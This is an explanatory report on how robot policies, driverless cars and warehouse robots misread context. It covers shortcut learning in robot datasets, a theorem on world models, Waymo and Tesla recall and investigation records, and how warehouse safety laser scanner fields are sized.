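Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, traced models' reliance on the wrong cues to the way researchers assemble training data. Large robot datasets combine many smaller ones, each from a laboratory with its own cameras, furniture and tasks. A network can often identify the laboratory from an image's background and so predict which tasks are likely. Three models trained on one such dataset were told to put a spoon on a towel but picked up a drink can, a task from a different part of the dataset.

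The researchers measured the link between a relevant factor u, such as the task, and an irrelevant one v, such as the camera's viewpoint. They used normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the factors are unrelated and 1 if each one completely determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, it equals:

4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint identifies the task perfectly. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in every combination, the tasks in each dataset contribute two bits and so do the viewpoints, which makes C 8 and lowers the result to 0.33.

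Variety in the training data helps only if the features that vary, such as viewpoint, don't identify the task. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. One model's success rate on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

The researchers also tested a physical arm with two cameras. They trained π0 on one task filmed from the first viewpoint and another filmed from the second, then swapped the viewpoints. The arm tended to perform the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the instruction, and it succeeded in only 20% of attempts. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the success rate to 75%, and the arm stopped choosing tasks by viewpoint. Using software to generate the missing views from existing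 images raised the rate from 20% to 55%. The experiment was small and used few objects, but the arm, the cameras and the original two tasks stayed the same, so the added data is a convincing explanation for the improvement.

### Picking and packing

A warehouse picking station suits these models in some ways, because its cameras, lighting and work surface can stay the same for months. But the items arrive in different positions, and the arm has to pick different items for different orders. Similar changes caused the models in LIBERO-PRO to fail.

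If the arm reaches for a memorised position, it will probably grasp nothing, and a sensor in the gripper can detect that. If it ignores which item was ordered, it may pick up the wrong one and pack it. The picking station would then record a successful grasp, so it needs a separate check, such as a barcode scan.

The simulated success rates do not predict how often a commercial station would fail. Researchers trained most of these models on a small set of demonstrations, and a company can collect many more at its own stations. More demonstrations will help only if they break the misleading links between cues and actions. If one station always handles bottles and another always handles boxes, a policy trained on both may learn to choose its grip by station rather than by object.

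Engineers can test for this fault by keeping the scene the same and asking for each item in turn, then keeping the instruction the same and moving the requested item, and finally removing that item. These tests are especially useful when a single network turns images into movements, because it may not produce a list of detected objects for engineers to inspect. If the arm picks the same item regardless of the instruction, the fault is in how the policy uses the instruction, even if it recognises every item.

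### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

A policy with a good world model should not reach for a bottle that is no longer there. Some researchers hope that networks will develop such a model on their own as they learn more tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this must happen under certain conditions, and presents the result as a reply to Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model.

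Their theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as fetching a part and then taking it to a bench, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities of what happens after each action stay the same over time.
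- The agent observes the full state and has at least two possible actions.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Given these conditions, anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another. The error of the estimate is at most:

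√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's gripper holds an object in 70% of attempts. The researchers ask the robot to choose between two goals, either at most k successes in ten attempts or more than k. The robot shows its choice by its first action. The best choice is "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 upwards. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 7 out of 10, so the researchers can estimate the probability from the robot's choices even if nobody can find it in the network.

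Longer goals give better estimates. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in an artificial world with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's last condition, but the average error still fell as they learned to handle longer goals.

### What the theorem leaves out

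The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, which only have to achieve goals in the next step. Richens and colleagues proved separately that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Roughly, the agent can know which action is most likely to work without knowing how likely that action is to work.

The theorem also does not cover narrow agents. The robot arms above could do a fixed set of tasks and often failed when an object moved, so they were far from competent at a wide range of goals. A policy that has learned only to stay in its lane and keep its distance is also too narrow. Such policies might still contain a world model, but the theorem gives no reason to assume they do.

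Even a capable agent may have a poor model of rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, δ is 0.1 and goals have 101 steps, the maximum error is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. The agent's behaviour could therefore be consistent with a model in which the event never happens. Many of the events that matter most for safety, such as a person stepping out from behind a van, are rare in any one moment of driving.

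The theorem also covers only the predictive part of a world model, not the record of the current state, because it assumes that the agent can observe everything. It therefore does not address the driverless car that loses sight of a police officer. It does not show that an agent uses its model to plan, either.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that cannot observe the full state and sometimes act at random. The extension requires δ to be below 0.5 and success to be measured by the true state of the world, whether or not the agent can detect it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A robot that learns from camera images, and only has to make those images look right, may therefore not need to know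 what is hidden from the camera.

### A world model that trains the driver

Engineers can also build a world model deliberately. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai used one to train a policy for a driver-assistance system on real roads. The world model is a network that predicts the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movements. The main version learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours of driving.

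The world model acts as a simulator during training. The policy outputs steering and acceleration commands, a separate formula calculates where the car would go, and the world model generates the image the camera would record there. The policy then receives that image and outputs its next commands. Training therefore includes the results of the policy's own mistakes, which ordinary recordings of good drivers do not contain.

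The world model also supplies the correct paths for the policy to learn. It receives a short clip from later in the original recording, so it can work out a path from the car's simulated position back to where the human driver ended up. Because this method requires images from the future, the world model can be used for simulation and training but cannot plan the car's route on the road.

A simulator can introduce its own shortcuts. Goff and colleagues also tried a simpler simulator that warped recorded images to show the view from a new position. The warping caused flaws that became more visible as the simulated car moved further from the recorded path. The policy learned to predict the right correction from these flaws, which real camera images do not have. The learned world model was meant to overcome this method's limits, but it also had errors. When the researchers made the simulated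 car drift half a metre to one side, the generated images showed a smaller drift.

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes this as a general risk of training inside a learned model, since a policy can exploit the model's errors and then fail in the real world. Waymo also has a generative world model, which produces camera and lidar data for rare scenes such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the company uses the model for simulation and published no benchmark results when it announced it. This model is separate from the world decoder that produces predictions and trajectories in Waymo's cars.

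comma.ai's in-car driving policy uses image features from the last two seconds, which is enough to estimate how nearby vehicles are moving. If a police officer signalled the car to stop three seconds ago and a lorry has since blocked the view, the signal is no longer in the policy's input, so the human driver has to remember it.

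## Context failures in driverless cars on public roads

Much of the evidence about driverless cars in service comes from the safety filings that companies send to NHTSA. Researchers can remove a bottle or swap a background in a laboratory to find out which cue a robot relies on, but they cannot rerun traffic on a public road this way. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls for cars that misjudged what something on the road meant or required. Recall 26E087 concerns the car that moved off when traffic hid a police officer. The table sorts the other four by where the context was lost.

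| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Where the context was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26E035 and 26E086 | 3,871 and 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | The software missed the closure or gave another hazard priority |
| 25E084 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on | The software responded to the bus, then applied the wrong rule |
| 26E026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater, then drove into it | The software detected the water, but its response was too weak |

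The vehicle numbers in Waymo's recalls count every car with the faulty software, even if only a few have met the conditions that expose the fault. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall means a software update or a new limit on where they drive.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo engineering director had already said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, and that collisions are more severe at higher speeds.

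In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars did not recognise the signs. The closures were planned, so a stored map could have supplied the context that the detector missed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identify closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing off the adjacent lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

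That wording covers both interpretation faults and recognition faults. Suppose a planner gives each path a penalty for its risks and chooses the path with the lowest total. Another vehicle is drifting into the car's lane, and cones line the other side. The penalties below are invented.

| Option | Cones detected, low penalty for crossing | Cones detected, high penalty for crossing | Cones missed |
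|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on in the lane | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Brake hard | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Drive between the cones | 8 | 30 | 0 |

With the low penalty, the car drives between the cones even though it has detected all of them. Raising the penalty makes it brake instead. But if the detector misses the cones, the car drives between them whatever the penalty. The car moves the same way in the first and last columns, so a witness could not tell the two cases apart.

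Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS that lanes were merging and cars were "all over the place" as his Waymo approached roadworks in May, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. By his account, the car sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. It drove through the zone with police chasing it, then left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. The car may have been avoiding the merging traffic, or it may not have recognised the roadworks at all, but a passenger could not tell which.

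Waymo's remedy for recall 26E035 included new software that was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards. The software also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in a construction zone, which gives some protection when the software is unsure. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one. It began installing the update on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and finished the update by 29 June.

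### The closures that followed the remedy

Cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Eight did so between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles marked the closures.

On 6 November, Waymo narrowed its operating domain to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes coned off for roadworks, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed recall 26E086 on 19 November.

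On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes the two incidents behind the order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles carrying out a traffic break.

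In a traffic break, officers hold back the traffic behind them, often to clear the road ahead for a crew or because of a crash. Passing a slow vehicle is normally acceptable on a freeway, but it was wrong here because the officers were driving slowly to prevent it. The DMV did not say whether the car failed to recognise the patrol vehicles or recognised them and treated them as ordinary slow traffic.

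According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV also pointed out that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The company responded by suspending driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, but rides on city streets continued. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that this was the second such pause of the year, after one in May.

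The new entries show that the June remedy was not sufficient, but it may still have lowered the rate of failure. Waymo described at least 13 entries over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. It had expanded its California service area in between, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, so its cars may have passed many more closures in the autumn. Nobody outside the company can calculate the rate without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

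### Waymo's reply

Waymo's main reply is that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. It also described the November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The absence of injuries is consistent with the cars still being able to detect and avoid people and vehicles after entering a closed lane.

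However, eleven entries are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven. The DMV was also concerned about the workers, vehicles and equipment in these zones. A closure separates them from traffic, and a car that enters at speed removes this protection even if it hits nobody.

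The calculation treats each entry as a separate trial, but the entries came in groups. One day in April accounts for five entries, and one day in May accounts for all seven of that month's Bay Area entries. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same scene. But when a human driver misses something, the next driver to arrive will often notice it.

Waymo issued its first recall after an especially clear context failure, described in CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024). A tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup's front end stuck out into a turn lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

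The direction a vehicle faces usually indicates where it will go, but a towed vehicle follows the tow truck. The pickup's position therefore had to be interpreted in relation to the tow truck. Both cars responded to the pickup as a vehicle, so the published account suggests that they detected it but misinterpreted what it was doing and mispredicted its path.

### School buses

In the United States, traffic must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. Recall 25E084 concerns the cars described earlier that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on because the software treated its own car as an obstruction. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. A separate feature checked whether the car was blocking a priority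 vehicle, such as a public bus or a school bus. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes flagged the waiting car as possibly in the way and needing to move.

Waymo did not publish the software's predictions. The software may have expected the bus to pull away soon, which would make a car waiting nearby seem to be in its way. Moving aside would be considerate if a city bus were trying to leave its stop. The flashing lights change what a driver should do, because the bus has stopped on purpose and the waiting car is not obstructing it.

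The feature for avoiding obstruction existed before the August release, but it caused this behaviour only when it received the new predictions. Engineers who tested the two parts separately could have found that both worked, so they also have to test them together in scenes where two rules conflict.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first event it later linked to the fault came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule.

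The software fault behind the recall may not explain every reported violation. By 5 December, the Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes and Atlanta's had counted six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. These totals are not directly comparable, because a school district can record an incident without Waymo receiving a citation, but some of the incidents may have had other causes.

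The incident that prompted the federal investigation may have been a context failure. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo that approached a bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, turned left around it, and only then passed the stop arm on the far side. NHTSA does not mention the car first stopping and then determining that it was in the way. The bus may have hidden the stop arm from the side street, though the flashing lights and the arm at the front of the bus were also signals to stop.

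### Violations after the school-bus update

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November updates had improved the cars' performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The Austin school district had asked the company to stop operating during the hours children travel to and from school. The 20th reported violation came after Waymo said it had fixed the fault.

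NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another incident, on the morning of 12 January 2026, in which a car lost the context in a different way. A school bus had stopped on an Austin street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

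The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from elsewhere, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth car had passed, the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

The Waymo car initially responded correctly, but a human assistant then wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. Changing the rule about obstructing buses would not have prevented the error, because the car had a direct answer about the signals. The NTSB has not yet explained why the software needed the assistant's input or why the assistant answered incorrectly. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, but a driverless service is supposed to be more reliable than they were.

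In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

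That reply is encouraging, but citations miss violations that nobody records or acts on, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Waymo could make a stronger case by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars encountered each month and the share they passed illegally. In December 2025, NHTSA had already asked for the number of encounters.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

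Unlike in the case of the missed ramp signs in Phoenix, the car had detected the hazard and reacted in the right direction. But a few centimetres of water and half a metre can look much the same from above, since the surface hides the road. This is perceptual aliasing, because a car can drive slowly through the shallow water but has to stop before the deep water.

Slowing down is a sensible first response to either. It reduces the risk of losing grip and gives the car more time to look for signs of how deep the water is, such as a kerb that disappears under the surface or other vehicles turning back. If the car reaches the edge without finding any, it still has to choose whether to enter, and driving in slowly is a compromise that works only if the water is shallow.

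Waymo did not say why the software tended not to stop, but the risk of stopping on a fast road could explain it. A safer option might be to stop where there is room to pull over, or to turn off before the flooded section, but the car would have to recognise the danger from further away.

Waymo introduced its interim weather limits and map changes on the day of the incident and decided on a recall four days later. These measures made the cars less likely to encounter deep water but did not change how they would respond to it. NHTSA therefore told Waymo to amend its report once it could describe a final remedy. CBS News reports that the company also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

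### Tesla's supervised system in poor visibility

All the Waymo cars above were driverless. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. Tesla says FSD handles most aspects of driving but requires drivers to stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. A crash with FSD on therefore involves both the software and the driver's response to it, so crash counts for FSD and Waymo are not directly comparable. Tesla also has a driverless car, the Cybercab, which NHTSA is investigating separately.

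NHTSA's main concern about FSD's response to its surroundings is poor camera visibility. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It added software to detect when glare, fog, dust or similar conditions degrade the camera images. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the second stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026, raises the concern that this software fails to detect degraded images or warns the driver too late. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

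Poor visibility is a kind of context because it changes what a lack of detections means. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a vehicle is in the lane ahead, and the detector reports nothing. In clear conditions, with a detection rate of 90%, the rule for updating a track after a miss lowers the probability of a vehicle to 9%. If glare has cut the detection rate to 10%, the probability falls only to 47%. A system that doesn't account for the glare will still lower it to 9% and treat the lane as probably clear, although a vehicle is almost as likely to be there as before.

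A supervised system also needs this information to tell the driver when to take over. If the car keeps driving smoothly and displays no warning, the driver may assume that it can still detect what is ahead. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) reports that drivers in the crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves.

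NHTSA has linked nine crashes to the concern, one of them fatal, and is reviewing six more incidents. In the crashes the agency examined, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Better memory could help only in the cases where FSD had detected the vehicle and then lost track of it.

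Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day it began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it described as eliminating the loss of camera performance in glare. If this works as described, it would deal with glare but not necessarily with fog or dust, which block light before it reaches the camera. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which cars had the feature, what tests it had done, and whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash. NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

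The investigation is unfinished, and in its July letter NHTSA still referred to an "alleged defect". The nine crashes may be an undercount, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying every relevant crash in the same way.

### What the filings do not disclose

The "Description of the cause" field on the standard federal form is blank in Waymo's reports on recalls 25E084, 26E026 and 26E035. Public information about the causes comes from the descriptions of the defect, the event and the remedy, which vary in how much detail they give.

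The school-bus report is the most informative because it identifies the change in prediction and the rule that took precedence, but it does not explain why the flashing lights failed to override that rule. The flood report shows that the software detected the water, but not whether it underestimated the depth or estimated it correctly and continued anyway. For the seven Bay Area cars, "and/or" leaves open whether the software missed the construction zone, gave it too little priority, or did both in different cars.

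News reports sometimes state a cause that the filings leave open. CBS News summarised the June recall as a repeated failure to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Waymo's wording supports this for the ramp signs in Phoenix, but for the Bay Area Waymo lists a failure to recognise the zone as only one possibility. Press accounts of the eight autumn entries likewise describe a failure to recognise closed lanes, but they may have left out an alternative given in the original.

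Waymo's June update is also weak evidence of the cause, because it improved both recognition and priorities. A careful company would do that if both had failed, or if it had found one fault and wanted to guard against the other. The update also slowed cars in possible construction zones, which would help with either fault.

The missing evidence probably exists. In its school-bus investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident, together with the car's planned path and its predictions of other road users' movements. Where this did not explain the car's behaviour, NHTSA asked for further views of the perception and planning data that had influenced the decision. It also asked for Waymo's assessment of the causes and failure mechanisms, and set a deadline of 20 January 2026, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

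For a closed lane, records like these would show whether the cones were on the car's list of objects, whether the software had grouped them into a closure, and how the planner had scored the alternatives.

Even investigators who can see a company's answers may not have a complete explanation. When NHTSA opened its query into the school-bus remedy ten months after that deadline, one of its stated aims was still to "identify the causes" of the later violations, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

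## Context failures in warehouse robots

A warehouse owner controls almost everything about the building its robots work in, whereas a robotaxi company cannot decide where road crews put their cones. The warehouse owner can decide who enters, which way the robots travel and what may stand on the floor. These choices can remove many of the ambiguities that a robot with little memory could not resolve.

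### Limiting context through the layout

The simplest measure is to fence the area so that people enter only after the robots have stopped. Anything that moves is then another robot, and the software that assigns routes already has its position. The robots read markers on the floor to correct their position estimates, and they make few decisions because their routes are fixed. The owner can also store the size and weight of every item in a database, so a robot does not have to estimate them from an image.

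The sensor maker SICK summarises German rules for industrial trucks in narrow aisles in the operating instructions for its microScan3 safety scanner. No other aisle may cross a narrow one, except as an escape route for staff, which leaves few places for a person to step out from the side. The floor height may vary by less than 5 mm over a length of 4 metres. A truck must slow to 2.5 km/h or stop before it leaves the aisle. SICK adds that goods stored at the scanner's height should not stick out into the aisle, because the truck would keep stopping for them.

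According to ProcessOnline, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks (ISO 3691-4) defines a system as one or more vehicles together with the facility, and sets requirements for the site's user as well as the manufacturer. This makes sense because an owner who moves a rack or opens a new doorway can make a robot unsafe even if the robot itself hasn't changed.

Many newer robots share aisles with people, which removes most of these guarantees. Someone may kneel at a low shelf, walk out from between two racks or leave a pallet on a route. A narrow upright shape at ankle height may be a table leg or a person's leg, so designers usually make the robot stop for both.

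### How the safety scanner works

A safety laser scanner sends out pulses of infrared light and measures how long the reflections take to return. A spinning mirror sweeps the pulses through a flat, fan-shaped area, which covers up to 275° on the microScan3. The installer draws a protective field inside this area. When something enters the field, the scanner switches off its safety outputs, and the control system stops the robot. Many robots also have a larger warning field that slows them down first.

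Before these scanners, guided vehicles relied on bump strips, which react only on contact, so the vehicles had to move slowly. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021) explains that scanners allowed much higher speeds, but operators still want the protective field as small as possible. A small field lets robots work closer together and reduces unnecessary stops.

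Dust and welding sparks can also cause unnecessary stops. By default, the scanner reacts only if it detects an object in two successive sweeps, and the installer can require more. If a sweep takes 50 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 7.5 cm before reacting for each extra sweep required.

### How long the field must be

The field has to be longer than the robot's stopping distance, which is:

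v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the total reaction time of the scanner and the robot, and a is the braking rate. The table uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared.

| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.13 m | 0.28 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | 0.80 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.13 m | 1.58 m |
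| 2.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.00 m | 2.60 m |

At 1.5 metres per second, the robot therefore needs about 1.6 metres before the installer adds any margin. SICK's method has several margins:

- **Measurement error:** 0.10 metres in SICK's example.
- **Feet:** 0.15 metres if the robot sits close to the floor. The scanner detects the leg, but the toes are nearer the robot.
- **Worn brakes:** an amount from the vehicle's documentation. SICK's example adds 10% to the stopping distance.
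- **Reflectors:** 0.35 metres if a highly reflective marker is within 6 metres of the field, because it can distort the measurements.

With the first three, the field grows to 1.98 metres, and a reflective marker nearby would make it 2.33 metres.

Installers do not always add these margins. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a summary of a study by the German accident insurers' research institute, reports that users often ignored the manufacturers' extra distances or poorly understood how scanners work. In this example, a field drawn at exactly 1.58 metres would be about 0.4 metres too short, so the scanner could detect a person correctly and still stop the robot too late.

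### Speed, load and the person's next step

A warehouse robot stores several fields and switches between them, because if it always used the longest one, it would stop for the racks whenever it turned into a narrow aisle. *Field switching and Personnel detection*, from MiR's documentation for a line of mobile robots, describes fields that grow as the robot speeds up. The robot stops for anything wider than about 70 mm and starts again only after the field has been clear for at least two seconds.

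The right field also depends on the load. If a heavy pallet reduces the braking rate from 1 to 0.7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance at 1.5 metres per second rises from 1.58 to 2.06 metres. If the robot kept the 1.58-metre field, it would still be moving at about 0.8 metres per second when it reached a person who had been standing at the field's edge.

The scanner's reading of the person is the same whether the robot is loaded or empty, so this is perceptual aliasing. Either another source, such as a weight sensor, has to supply the load, or the installer can size every field for the heaviest load and accept more stops. Leuze's *Parallel approach*, a guide from another scanner maker, notes that testing under ISO 3691-4 must cover the most unfavourable conditions, including load and slope.

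SICK warns that a person may already be inside a new field when the scanner switches to it. A robot that accelerates before the scanner switches may no longer have room to stop.

SICK's calculation also leaves out the person's walking speed, because it assumes that the person notices the danger and stands still. Its formula for fixed machines assumes instead that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. If a worker looking at a handheld screen walked towards the robot at that speed, and the field was 1.98 metres long, the robot would still be moving at about 1.1 metres per second when they met.

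A clear field can also be misleading, because the person may have walked away or may have stepped into a gap between the scanner and the dangerous part of the machine. Where people could stand undetected in such a gap, SICK tells planners to consider a restart interlock, a simple form of memory that keeps the machine stopped until someone resets it.

### What the scanning plane misses

SICK requires installers of mobile robots to put the scanning plane no more than 200 mm above the floor so that the scanner can detect someone lying down, and says 150 mm suits many robots. At that height the scanner detects legs well, but it can miss anything that sticks out above the plane. A table top, an overhanging load or the raised forks of a parked truck may be in the robot's path while the scanner's protective field is clear.

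Bostelman and Shackleford (2008), in *Performance Measurements of a 3D Imager and Color Camera Viewing Forklift Tines*, tested a possible remedy at the US standards agency NIST. They pushed a 3D imaging sensor on a cart towards forks raised 25 or 50 cm above the floor. The sensor detected the higher forks at close range but mostly missed them from further away.

A steel plate on the floor also produced sensor readings much like those from the forks. The researchers set their software to ignore everything below about 25 cm, which reduced the false readings but hid the lower forks completely in two tests.

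The largest improvement came from changing the surroundings. With fluorescent paint on the forks and white card on the floor, the sensor detected the forks 93% and 100% of the time in two slow approaches, and 67% of the time in a faster one. Sensors have improved greatly since 2008, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. But painting forks and floors is still a cheap way to make an obstacle easier to detect.

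Robots can miss objects below the sensing plane. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (Shih, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that lidar and ultrasonic sensors often fail to detect small objects near a robot's base. The researchers, from the University of Michigan and General Motors, tried three additions. The first projected a line of laser light onto the floor and used a camera to find breaks in it. It missed objects in fewer than 5% of trials, mainly very thin ones such as rubber bands and zip ties.

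The second addition estimated an object's height from how far the line shifted in the image, with a typical error of 17.8 mm. The robot can't decide what to do from height alone, because a hand flat on the floor is lower than many harmless pieces of packaging. The third addition was therefore a learned detector, which scored a perfect average precision. That score is probably due more to a narrow set of test images than to the problem being solved, since the researchers had few real images of this kind and added synthetic ones.

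Shih and colleagues also drew up a table of what the robot should do about each kind of object. The robot should continue past small tools and scraps of plastic film but stop for small machine parts. Gloves appear twice, as small tools, for which the robot should continue, and as safety equipment, for which it should stop or take another route. A glove could be rubbish or could have a hand in it, so even a detector that labels every glove correctly would not settle what the robot should do.

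Drops are even harder for a horizontal scanner to detect. Its scanning plane passes over the edge of a loading dock or staircase, so the reading is the same as for clear floor. The owner can put up a barrier that the scanner will detect, or mark the area as forbidden on the robot's map, though the marking works only while the robot's position estimate is correct.

Other equipment can also block a low scanner's view. The 2021 study *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* compared ways of detecting people at an industrial site. Methods that used a flat laser scan were the weakest overall, partly because carts, brooms and the forks of other vehicles hid people's legs, and because some people were sitting or kneeling.

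In a less crowded storage area, however, the best of these methods beat all but the newest detectors that used three-dimensional lidar or depth cameras. The comparison tested how well the methods recognise people, which a protective field does not need to do. If a cart hides a worker's legs, the robot stops for the cart. But software that plans a path around the cart may have no record of the person behind it.

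### Glass, mirrors and dark surfaces

A painted wall scatters a laser pulse in many directions, so some of the light returns to the sensor. A mirror reflects most of the light in one direction, and glass also lets some of it through, as *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans* explains. The sensor may therefore measure the distance to an object behind the glass or reflected in the mirror, or it may receive no light back.

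Lidar detects glass reliably only at close range and nearly head-on, according to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026). SICK says that its scanner does not detect transparent objects, and the company tells installers to keep mirrors out of the protective field.

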